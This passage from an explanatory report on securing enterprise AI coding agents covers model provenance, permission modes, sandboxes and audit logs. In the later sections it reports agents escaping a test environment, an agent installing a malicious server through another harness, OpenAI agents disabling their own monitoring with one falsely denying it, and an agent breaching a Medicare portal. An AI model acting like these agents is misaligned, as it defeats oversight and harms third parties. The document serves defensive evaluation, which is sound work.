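The host is harder to identify from outside. A security team that watches the network can see which server the harness contacts, but this is often the vendor's own server, which passes the text on to another company. The vendor's list of subcontractors is more informative. European data protection law requires a vendor to tell its business customers which subcontractors process personal data for it, and to warn them when the list changes. Many vendors publish the list. However, it can omit the developer of the base model. For Composer 2, a complete list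 would have named Fireworks AI but not Moonshot, which developed the base model but did not receive the customers' text.

For the harness, the best evidence is a signed release. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key that only the publisher should hold. The customer's computer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one character of the file makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show what the file contains or who wrote its parts, and an intruder who gets into the vendor's release system can obtain a valid signature.

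A software bill of materials can help a buyer identify who made an agent's parts, since it usually gives each component's version, supplier and hash. Vendors can generate one automatically, because software projects already keep machine-readable lists of the libraries they use. Customers can then search it for components that turn out to be dangerous. But it describes only one build of the harness, and some harnesses update themselves every few days. Also, a harness that sends prompts to a remote model contains only the model's address, so its bill of materials can be complete and correct without mentioning the model.

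### The weights

Buyers have the most trouble finding out who trained the weights, and they rely mainly on what the vendor tells them. An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials to cover the model, its base model, the training data and the licences. The two main formats for software bills, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for this. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for model provenance, but the recommendation comes from two committee chairmen and is not binding.

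The comparison with software is also a little misleading, because an automatic tool can find most of a program's libraries in its project files. A model's weights are only numbers and don't include the name of the data or the earlier model used to produce them, so someone at the vendor has to enter the base model by hand. An AI bill of materials for Composer 2 would have revealed Kimi only if Anysphere had entered it, and Anysphere left Kimi out of its launch announcement. A bill of materials would still have been useful, because a company is more likely to leave something out of a blog post than to write a false statement in a document that its customers' lawyers will keep.

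Model cards have the same weakness. Google researchers proposed these short public documents in 2019 to describe what a model is for, how its makers trained it and how well it performs. Hugging Face's cards have a field for the base model, which the site uses to draw family trees. The trees are useful when developers fill in the field honestly, but a model whose developer leaves it empty appears to have no parent. Luong's figure of 100,000 derivatives is therefore probably too low if it relies on these declarations. Developers of closed models also publish cards, but they usually describe the training data only in general terms.

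A contract gives the vendor a stronger reason to be accurate. The buyer can ask the vendor to warrant whose weights each of its models was built from, and to give notice before changing the base model or the host. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost at once. A firm that needs six months to switch would gain little from 30 days' notice. A warranty covers only what the vendor knows. A vendor that buys a customized model may pass on its supplier's false answer in good faith, and the buyer can claim damages only after someone discovers that the answer was false.

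If a model's weights are available, a buyer can often find out where it came from without the vendor's help. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so comparing two models with the same structure can show that one started from the other. The vocabulary into which a model splits text is another clue, because developers who adapt a model rarely replace its vocabulary. Customers of Cursor or Claude Code never receive the weights, though, so they can only send text and examine the responses.

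A buyer can't identify a model by asking its name. The harness may include an instruction to use a product name, and models pick up names from their training text. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT.

Statistical tests do better. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one based on the observation that a derived model keeps many of its parent's habits. The test sends the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often they produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word). Because any two competent models will often agree, it also compares the suspect with a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models, the test labels it a descendant. On more than 600 models, the test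 found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the models it labelled as descendants really were.

Those results are impressive for a method that needs no access to the weights, but a buyer would face harder conditions. The largest models in the study had about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Cursor also trained its models far more heavily than most people who adapt an open model, and the more someone trains a model, the fewer of its parent's behaviors are likely to survive. The harness adds its own instructions to every prompt, which makes the comparison less clear. The tester also needs a candidate parent model and access to it. Testing Composer 2 against Kimi is easy once somebody suspects Kimi, but a buyer with no suspicion would have to try every plausible base model, and each extra test adds another chance of a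 false match.

For a large purchase, an outside laboratory could reasonably run such tests to check the vendor's written answer. A match would justify pointed questions. Finding no match would be weak evidence that the vendor trained the model from scratch, because the test misses between a tenth and a fifth of models derived from another model, even under favourable conditions.

### Models trained on another model's answers

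A model can be derived from another without sharing any of its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire much of the old one's ability, but a buyer can't detect this by comparing weights. Behaviour is a poor guide as well. A model may resemble ChatGPT because its developer distilled ChatGPT, or because the public web now contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

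Distillation also makes a model's national origin harder to define. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's awareness. An American company that builds on one of those developers' open models may therefore be selling a product whose abilities came partly from an American laboratory by way of a Chinese one. The usual documents would not show this. A bill of materials could list the other model's answers under training data, but American laboratories generally forbid customers to use their models' output to train competitors, so a developer that has done so has a strong reason to omit the entry.

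The company whose model someone copied has the best evidence of the copying. It can look for groups of accounts sending unusual volumes of similar questions, and the committees write that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy models. A buyer has no access to those records. It can ask whether the vendor or the developer of the vendor's base model trained on another model's output, but it has no practical way to test a denial.

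## What do permission settings and sandboxes actually restrict?

A buyer who cannot find out who trained a model can still limit what an agent using it may do. The agent's harness applies permission rules before a command runs, so they work only if a person or a program judges the command correctly in advance. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox while the command runs. A sandbox doesn't depend on judging each command, but somebody has to know which files and servers the job requires.

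### One command, from request to running process

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test finds that a package is missing and asks to install it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code checks such a request in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews commands in place of the developer:

1. The harness compares the command with the written rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule normally lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt for the developer.
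2. If no rule matches, the harness automatically approves most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder. Installing a package is neither, so the request goes on.
3. A classifier, which by default is another Claude model, reviews the command. It normally lets the agent install packages that the project's own files already list. It blocks commands that download a program and run it straight away, as well as production deployments and the permanent deletion of files that existed before the session.
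4. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the developer.

If the classifier returns no verdict, the harness refuses the command. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier receives the developer's messages and treats "don't push" as a reason to block pushes. But the harness doesn't store such remarks as rules, so they can be lost like any other early instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

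After approving the installation, the harness starts it as a process. Without the sandbox, that process has all of the developer's access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox lets the process write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. The operating system blocks the package's install script from changing the developer's other files, whatever the classifier decided. The sandboxed process can reach the internet only through a proxy, a small program on the same laptop that compares each requested address with a list of approved ones. The list starts empty, so the developer must approve the package registry the first time. In auto mode the classifier does this instead, and its approval covers only that one command.

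Any processes that the installation starts inherit the same limits, so the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". This is particularly useful for installing packages, because usually neither the developer nor the classifier has read the install script.

The strength of the boundary depends on what enforces it. The usual tools on a laptop, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, confine a process that still uses the laptop's own kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel could let the process out. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, is a stripped-down virtual computer with its own kernel. Prasakis (2026) explains in *SideKernel* that a hostile process would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine before it reached the laptop. Cloud companies use microVMs to run code from customers they don't know.

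### Modes, defaults and administrator locks

Claude Code has six permission modes. Manual mode requires approval for most edits, commands and network requests, while another mode lets the agent edit project files without approval. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes but doesn't edit it. "Don't ask" mode blocks any action that would otherwise require approval, which suits unattended automated jobs. The other two are auto mode and bypass mode. Bypass mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic advises using it only inside a container or virtual machine.

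Other harnesses offer similar choices. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes four modes in Gemini CLI, from read-only planning to one that approves everything. Codex has separate settings for what the agent can technically reach and when it must ask for approval.

The table compares what the three vendors document for their current products.

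| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky commands by default | A classifier model, in terminal and VS Code sessions | The user, when the approval policy requires it | The user, for each tool call |
| Operating-system sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On | A macOS profile or a container; the default profile limits writing |
| Network for shell commands | Open if the sandbox is off, approved addresses only if it is on | Off | Open under the default macOS profile |
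| Strongest administrator control | Managed settings that can require the sandbox and disable auto and bypass modes | A requirements file listing the permitted approval policies and sandbox modes | Admin controls that users cannot override locally |

Anthropic and OpenAI have made nearly opposite choices. A new Claude Code session relies on a model to judge each risky command, and it runs the approved ones without an operating-system sandbox. Codex relies mainly on the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it starts with the network off and its access typically limited to the current workspace. Customers can also have Codex send approval requests to a reviewer model. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's setup for its own staff, in which the reviewer is on and the sandbox is compulsory. Customers could reasonably copy this setup with either product.

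Many harnesses have no built-in sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found native sandboxes in Codex and Gemini CLI and an optional one in Claude Code, but none in Hermes, OpenCode, Mistral Vibe or Pi. Hermes has none although it is among the largest of the eleven harnesses, but it does refuse a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off. Pi omits a sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A reviewer therefore can't assume that one product has a sandbox because another does.

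Default permission settings also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to switch on. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan. Claude Code keeps any starting mode that someone has already set, and organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual. Other companies that approved Claude Code expecting a person to confirm each command may have lost that control through an update.

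Administrators can prevent this by locking the settings. For Claude Code, they can turn off auto mode and bypass mode for everyone and make the sandbox compulsory. Making the sandbox compulsory takes three settings. The first turns the sandbox on, the second stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run, and the third prevents a command that fails inside the sandbox from running again outside it. Without the second setting, Claude Code runs commands unconfined on a machine where the sandbox can't start. With that setting on, developers on native Windows would have to use Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows, because the sandbox doesn't work on native Windows. Codex has its own Windows sandbox, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

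OpenAI gives an example of a requirements file for Codex that forbids running without approvals or without a sandbox. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* describes system-wide settings files that apply to every user of a machine, but users with sufficient privileges can edit them. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* therefore recommends the centrally managed controls for enforcing policy. When several rules match the same request, Google's *Policy engine* ranks the administrator's rules above the user's, and the user's above any that came with the project.

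The ranking matters because a project's files may come from strangers. Claude Code similarly ignores project settings that would start a session in auto or bypass mode. These locks don't restrict developers, who can still type any command in an ordinary terminal.

### Files, network and credentials

A sandbox's file limits are often weaker than people expect. Claude Code's sandbox limits writing by default, and it blocks changes to Claude Code's own configuration so that a command can't give itself more permissions that way. But by default it lets a command read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Administrators can list files that commands may not read, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files. According to OpenAI, Codex can also make chosen files unreadable while still letting the agent write to the project.

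Limiting writes doesn't stop leaks, because a command can read a customer list and send it to an outside server without changing any files. Network limits address this by keeping the data from leaving the machine, but they also need file limits to be effective. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes file isolation as especially important for stopping a hijacked agent from modifying system files, and Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that with file isolation off, a command could widen its own access the next time it runs.

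Limiting an agent to approved addresses is a fairly crude control. Claude Code's proxy checks the server's name but by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so approving a site lets the agent send anything there. Wang and Zheng argue that useful rules often have to be more specific. For example, a company might let an agent download from a package registry but not publish to it. Their Linux sandbox, Sandlock, can apply rules like this by method, server and path. To do this for encrypted connections, it must decrypt the traffic, so the confined programs have to accept a certificate that the sandbox issues. Many companies already inspect staff web traffic this way, though it creates another place where secrets are readable.

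An agent with credentials can act on machines outside its local sandbox. For example, an agent with a cloud password can delete a remote database even if it runs on a laptop that tightly limits its access to files.

One remedy is to let the agent use a credential without possessing it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key, so a command that prints or copies its credentials reveals only the placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved server. SideKernel, a microVM sandbox that Prasakis built for Claude Code on Macs, uses the same principle. A small program outside the virtual machine adds the Claude login to each request, and the login doesn't stay inside the machine.

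This prevents theft of the key, but while the session lasts, the agent can still do anything the key permits on the approved server. The key therefore needs narrow permissions and a short life, which the cloud provider or code host has to enforce because neither the harness nor the laptop can. If the key can only read a test database, the agent can't use it to access the production database, even if every other control fails.

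An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, receive text from strangers and communicate with the outside world, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Wang and Zheng suggest dividing the job so that no single step has all three abilities. One process might read the private data without network access, then pass its results to another that has network access but can't open the original files. The operating system enforces the division even if an attacker has hijacked one step, though that step can still influence the next through the text it hands over. Someone also has to divide the job sensibly, which seems practical for fixing a test but may not be for an open-ended request such as "find out why customers are complaining".

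### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each command would be the safest setting if people read every prompt carefully. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which developers who repeatedly click "approve" start paying less attention to what they are approving. Because most requests are harmless, their inattention usually has no consequences that would correct it.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the harness can run a command without asking if the command can do little damage. According to Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing*, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure comes from the vendor's own staff, who probably know the tool better than most users. It doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether fewer harmful commands ran.

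Auto mode also cuts prompts by having a model review actions instead of a person. The model doesn't tire of repeated prompts as a developer might, but it can still misjudge a command, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Codex's reviewer model works in much the same way and blocks the action if it doesn't decide in time.

Prompts are still worth keeping. In the study by Qu and colleagues, the harness that stopped to ask overstepped far less than the others. A sensible design keeps prompts rare and reserves them for actions a sandbox can't contain, such as deploying to production or sending a message to a customer. Claude Code's ask rules let a company require human approval for specific commands even in auto mode.

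### What tests of these controls have measured

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) asked whether a security team could give developers a set of controls in one package. Gore first ran 23 simple tests on Claude Code and Codex, with both agents set to allow every action. The tests included planted instructions, malicious extensions and attempts to reach forbidden folders. A pass scored one point and a partly bad outcome scored half a point. Gore then added an operating-system sandbox called nono, a scanner for extensions, a filter for malicious text and a rule against deleting files.

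| Agent | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% |
| SHarD, built on the Pi harness | 52.3% | 78.3% |

SHarD, Gore's own package, installs a harness, the sandbox, the scanner and the deletion rule with a single command. SHarD and the protected Claude Code both scored 100% on the categories these controls were meant to cover, while Codex scored 75%. Codex did worse partly because its built-in network proxy conflicted with nono's, so Gore couldn't apply network filtering to it. A company that adds its own controls to a vendor's should expect some similar conflicts.

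The text filter triggered on only one of the nine tests designed for it and improved neither agent's score. It also mistook the extension scanner for an attack, which broke the scanner, so Gore left the filter out of SHarD. The controls that worked restricted what an agent could do or install. The filter's failure is only weak evidence against text filters in general.

These results show only that the controls function. The tests were basic checks rather than determined attacks, and the scores imply that only six of the 23 concerned the sandbox and two the deletion rule, so one test could change the deletion score by 50 points. Gore designed SHarD for distribution to many users but tested it on one developer machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thousand developers would keep such controls switched on.

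In the study, Gore asked the unprotected Pi harness to install a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support tool servers, so the agent unexpectedly searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. No permission rule inside Claude Code could have prevented this, because a different program made the change, but a sandbox that kept Pi inside its own project folder would have.

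Wang and Zheng measured how much time confinement adds. On an ordinary Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command. From start to finish, it was about 44 times faster than launching a Docker container, a common way of isolating software. An agent that ran 60 commands in a minute would spend about a third of a second on Sandlock, against roughly 16 seconds if each command needed a new container. But a company can keep one container open for a whole session, which removes most of the difference. A Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. Checking network destinations added about 35 microseconds to a short exchange, which is negligible when a model call takes a tenth of a second or more.

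The same study ran ten checks of what Sandlock should allow or block, such as reading a forbidden folder or connecting to an unapproved server, and Sandlock passed all ten. None of the checks involved an attacker trying to defeat the rules. Sandlock needs a recent Linux kernel and doesn't protect against flaws in that kernel. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many parties.

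SideKernel uses that stronger boundary, but Prasakis's 23 tests measured convenience, not security or speed. They checked whether a sandbox could share files with the Mac, handle network connections and keep its setup between sessions. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free commercial product, each passed 19, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and also scored it, and it has had no formal security review. SideKernel can block all internet access except to Anthropic's servers, but unlike with the other four products, users can't approve individual sites.

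Prasakis tested how convenient sandboxes are because many people who could use one don't. Of 68 agent users who answered an informal survey, 38.2% were running their agent in an isolated environment, 10.3% had stopped doing so, and 51.5% had never tried. A third of respondents worked in security, so isolation is probably less common among ordinary developers. Those who had used an isolated environment complained mainly about having to set everything up again and getting network connections to work. Of the 35 who had never used one, 60% hadn't considered it, and seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until someone turns it on, so some of those seven may have had no sandbox at all.

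### What each layer does about the four harms

Permission rules and sandboxes complement each other best against agent hijacking. Permission rules can catch a suspicious command, but an attacker who has fooled one model may also fool the model that reviews the command. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what the attacker's text says. A hijacked agent confined to one project, with no unapproved network access and no valuable keys, can damage that project but little else.

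Overstepping is harder to contain because much of it happens within the access the agent has been given. A sandbox stops an agent from cleaning up the wrong part of the disk. It wouldn't have stopped the agent in the study by Chen and colleagues that emptied a source file, because the agent needed to write to that file. Permission rules work better against recognizable acts such as deleting cloud storage, and backups work better still. If the agent has a legitimate production key, the sandbox can't block disastrous requests while allowing correct ones.

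What an attacker can do with a compromised component depends on where it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Tool servers on the same laptop and hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically) run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, so the sandbox may not restrict a malicious extension at all. Claude Code's file tools also run outside it, but permission rules still apply to them. According to Anthropic, running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts all of these.

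The vendor's own software applies the permission rules, so a vendor that acts against its customer controls them. In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's servers now review risky commands in the same exchange that produces them. This is efficient and probably makes no difference if the vendor is honest, but it means the same company supplies and approves the commands. The built-in sandbox has a related weakness. The operating system enforces it reliably, but the vendor's program controls whether it starts and with what limits.

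### Can a company safely run any agent if it contains it?

There is a good case that a company with working containment could stop worrying about who made an agent. Every model can make mistakes and attackers can hijack any of them, so the company needs containment even for vendors it trusts. Provenance is hard to verify and can change quickly, while an administrator can test a network rule in a minute. Prasakis takes the argument furthest by treating the agent as the adversary, on the grounds that the reason an agent turned hostile makes no difference to the design. On this view, a company would do better to spend its budget for investigating vendors on virtual machines and keys with narrower permissions.

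This is a strong argument for containing every agent, but a weaker one for ignoring who made it, because useful work needs access. An agent can't fix code that it can't read, and a software company's code may be the most valuable thing on the laptop. If the vendor also hosts the model, the network rules have to let the agent reach the vendor's servers. Even in a virtual machine that blocks every other address, the agent can send the vendor whatever it reads. Anthropic's documentation states more generally that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read.

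A company can close that channel by running an open-weight model on its own servers and cutting the agent off from the internet. The agent's code still has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Colleagues merge it, the build system runs it, and it eventually reaches production, where it has access the agent never had and the sandbox on the developer's laptop no longer restricts it. Claude Code's classifier checks for some dangerous changes, such as a build script that would send a password somewhere new, but otherwise the protection is code review. Reviewers who read hundreds of lines of AI-written code a day can tire much as developers do when approving commands.

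The vendor usually writes and updates the harness. Sandlock's design confines only the commands that the agent's runtime launches and assumes that the runtime itself is trustworthy, which is reasonable only if the vendor is honest. Administrator locks also depend on the harness, because an update could change how the program interprets them. An outer boundary avoids this dependence, provided that the company gets it from someone other than the vendor, configures it where the harness can't make changes, and decides when to install new versions. Delaying updates also delays fixes for security flaws.

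Sandbox boundaries can also fail. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Prasakis recounts, OpenAI's agent found and exploited a series of vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and reach the internet. Few companies will face anything similar from a coding assistant this year, but OpenAI had meant to contain that agent and had more expertise than nearly any customer. A company that admits an agent it distrusts solely because the agent will run in a virtual machine is assuming that its own boundary is stronger than OpenAI's was.

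## What do audit logs record, and who can check them?

A company needs an audit log to work out what happened when a sandbox fails or an agent misuses access it was meant to have. The log records what the agent did, when, and under whose identity. Even a detailed log can be poor evidence if the agent could have edited it, and it doesn't help a customer who can't get it from the vendor.

### What a useful entry contains

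In the opening example, a developer asks an agent to "fix the failing tests" and the agent finds that a package is missing. The table shows an invented log entry for installing that package.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the session | 3 December 2026, 10:42:17 UTC; session 7f3a, action 9 |
| Request | "fix the failing tests" |
| Command | `pip install requests==2.32.3` |
| Result | Succeeded after 3.8 seconds |
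| Files touched | 71 created in the project's library folder; none changed or deleted elsewhere |
| Network | Package registry only |
| Identity | Agent acting for m.keller on laptop DEV-118 |
| Approver | Automatic reviewer; no person asked |
| Model and harness | Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's servers; Claude Code 2.1.283 |

People tend to leave the developer's request out of audit logs, but without it nobody can judge whether the agent overstepped. For example, installing a package is reasonable if the developer asked the agent to make tests pass, but odd if they asked for a summary of the README. Reviewers could use the approver field to see that an update had replaced human approval with a classifier. A security team can use the version field to list every laptop that ran a faulty release.

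A log that stores full output also stores any password a test prints, and everyone who can search the log can read that password. Tracekit Box, the sandbox that Ghosh built, records which secret an agent used and where the agent sent it, but never the secret's value. When a command receives a large block of data, the log stores only the data's hash and size. An investigator who has a file can later use the hash to check whether it was the one the agent used.

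### Where the records come from

No single program can fill in a complete audit log entry, so the customer has to combine records from several places. This is much easier if the records share a session number and have accurate timestamps.

| Source | Records well | Misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Request, tool calls, approvals, versions | What a command's own subprocesses did | Customer, on the laptop |
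| Operating system | Programs started, files opened | Why the agent did it | Customer, if it manages the laptop |
| Network proxy | Destinations, times, amount of data | Contents of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy decrypts it | Customer |
| Vendor's servers | Prompts, replies, commands the model asked for | Effects that never appeared in a command's output | Vendor, which may offer an export |
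| Systems the agent reached, such as a code host or database | Changes made with a given credential | The request, and often whether an agent was involved | Customer or its other suppliers |

The harness keeps the fullest record, but its makers designed that record mainly to let users resume a session. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions, which shows that these transcripts are ordinary files. The harness also records only what passes through it. When Gore's Pi agent installed a malicious server in Claude Code, Claude Code had no tool call of its own to record because it had not performed the installation.

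### What vendors give business customers

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can each send a running log of events to a server the customer chooses, in an open format called OpenTelemetry, if an administrator turns this on. Claude Code and Codex leave out the text of prompts unless the administrator enables that separately, so a company that keeps this default may see that a command ran without seeing what the developer asked for.

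A vendor's logs may not cover all its products. When Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for office work, in early 2026, it warned on its help pages that Cowork activity did not appear in the audit logs, data exports or compliance interface available to business customers. Vendors often fill such gaps later, so a reviewer should ask about each product by name and record the date of the answer.

OpenAI's monitoring depends on how a customer's software connects to its models. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for models acting against human intentions. The system covers requests through OpenAI's Responses interface, but it can halt a conversation automatically only if the software carries context between requests in one of three ways. Otherwise the customer can receive an alert but has to stop the agent. The system doesn't cover requests through Chat Completions, an older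 interface, though other safety checks still apply there. Two harnesses running the same OpenAI model can therefore get different protection, and their users would have no reason to notice.

Microsoft splits its records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the main audit log holds only metadata about each use, while the prompts and replies are in a separate tool for legal and compliance investigations. Splunk sells log-analysis software, but it is describing a design that Microsoft chose for privacy.

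Even documented logging can fail without anyone noticing. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot's audit log was unreliable while trying to trigger it for a product test. The log normally named the file Copilot had summarized, but omitted it if the user worded the request in a certain way. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* points out that this could happen by chance, so logs could be incomplete even at companies where nobody meant to hide anything. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same fault about a year earlier.

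Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It told Korman it didn't plan to notify customers, and heise online's *AI assistant* reported that the company had informed neither those affected nor the public. A customer investigating a leak from that summer could search the log, find nothing and wrongly clear someone.

Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, had a related gap. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs made a series of changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. Four kinds of change left no entries: removing an agent's login requirement, switching off its detailed logging, sharing it and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous outsiders and turned off the record of their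 conversations. The usual Copilot entry would not have appeared either, because it requires a logged-in user.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests the log entries for changes to login and logging settings appeared only sometimes or not at all. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem, and it was still happening in March 2026. Datadog sells monitoring, so it benefits from such findings. But any customer can repeat the test on its own agents in an afternoon, and doing so is probably the most useful check a reviewer can make on a vendor's logs.

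Audit logs don't cover events from before logging began. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that between late October and mid-November 2025 it would start recording the changes they made to Copilot agents in its admin centre. An investigator looking into a change made that spring would need other evidence.

### Whose name goes on the action

When an agent runs under a developer's account, the logs record its actions under her name. If a production database is deleted, its log may show her login whether she typed the command, the agent misunderstood her, or the agent followed a malicious instruction in a README. She could be blamed for a deletion she never saw, and a dishonest employee could delete a database and blame the agent.

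On a managed laptop, security software can usually tell an agent's commands from typed ones because it records which program started each command, and the harness starts the agent's. But a database that the agent connects to receives only a login, so someone has to match its log to the laptop's by time. A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and logs both the agent's name and the developer's, as in the invented entry. An administrator can then also revoke the agent's access without locking out the developer.

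Similarly, when Copilot opens a file for an employee, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access by that person. Korman thinks this is right, since the employee never opened the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for ordinary file accesses when checking what a departing employee took will miss everything the employee obtained through Copilot.

Attribution is hardest when many people share one agent. In Goel's scenario, the agent has a single corporate identity, so the code host would record the agent as the visitor every time. Without the agent's own log, no record would connect a visit to the employee who asked for it.

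### Records the agent can't rewrite

The session file in a developer's home folder belongs to the account the agent runs under, so an unconfined agent can edit or delete it. An intruder who has hijacked the agent can do the same. This matters even if the agent isn't malicious, as two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 suggest.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It did so because of an earlier instruction not to send messages, which had been given for a different step. Another agent, while moving a program to a new version, removed the program's monitoring to match the example it was copying, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behavior might be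 a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

In both cases the agent had access to the monitoring through its ordinary work. The false denial is also a good reason not to treat an agent's closing summary as a record, though it is often the only account a busy developer reads.

The simplest remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a server that the agent can't access. The agent might still stop the copying, but a security team can watch for working laptops that suddenly stop sending entries. However, the customer's administrators can alter the copy, which matters if the customer and the vendor later blame each other.

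Tracekit, the recording system inside Ghosh's sandbox, adds signatures. Before an action goes ahead, a separate program called the signer receives a description of it, allows or refuses it, and signs the decision with a secret key it holds. A hash also links each record to the one before, so changing or deleting an entry breaks every later link. Whoever controls the signer could in principle rebuild the whole chain, so other machines can act as witnesses and countersign the state of the record at intervals. A rebuilt chain would not match what they had signed.

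Signatures protect only the actions that reach the signer. Ghosh mentions a research agent at OpenAI that reached an external chatbot by a route its network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box therefore runs the agent in a microVM with no network card. The few ways out of the microVM pass through the host computer, where the signer decides whether to allow each connection and whether each file may return to the project. The system doesn't run without a signer, and it stops the job if it can't keep a required record.

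Ghosh also notes that the signed record doesn't list every process the agent starts inside the virtual machine or judge what the agent sends to an approved server. Verification shows that nobody altered the record, but the agent may still have done the job badly. The system also relies on the host's administrators being honest, and in the simplest set-up another program under the same user account could reach the signing key. All 13 end-to-end checks passed, and tests with malformed input exposed nine flaws, which Ghosh fixed. But this is a first version tested by its own author, and a company that wants the benefits today would more likely send its logs to a separate, locked-down server.

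### When only the vendor has the log

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. The government was not OpenAI's customer, but the incident is the clearest public example of a vendor holding the evidence of what its agent did.

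Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI had taken 54 days to find the event in its own records, and it took another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency took a day and a half to notice it. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

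OpenAI reported in its email "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The agency could investigate its own server, but only OpenAI knew what the agent had been asked to do and what it tried. Martin (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. By then researchers were disputing whether the agent had hacked anything, since archived copies suggested that the site sent visitors to a page that needed no login. In its email, OpenAI describes the model getting the server to carry out instructions, which sounds like more than reading a public page, but outsiders can't settle the point without the logs.

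Some evidence came from elsewhere. Martin reports that the research group Transluce used a public web-scanning service's records to find agents probing other sites in May and June, and linked the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI said much of this overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

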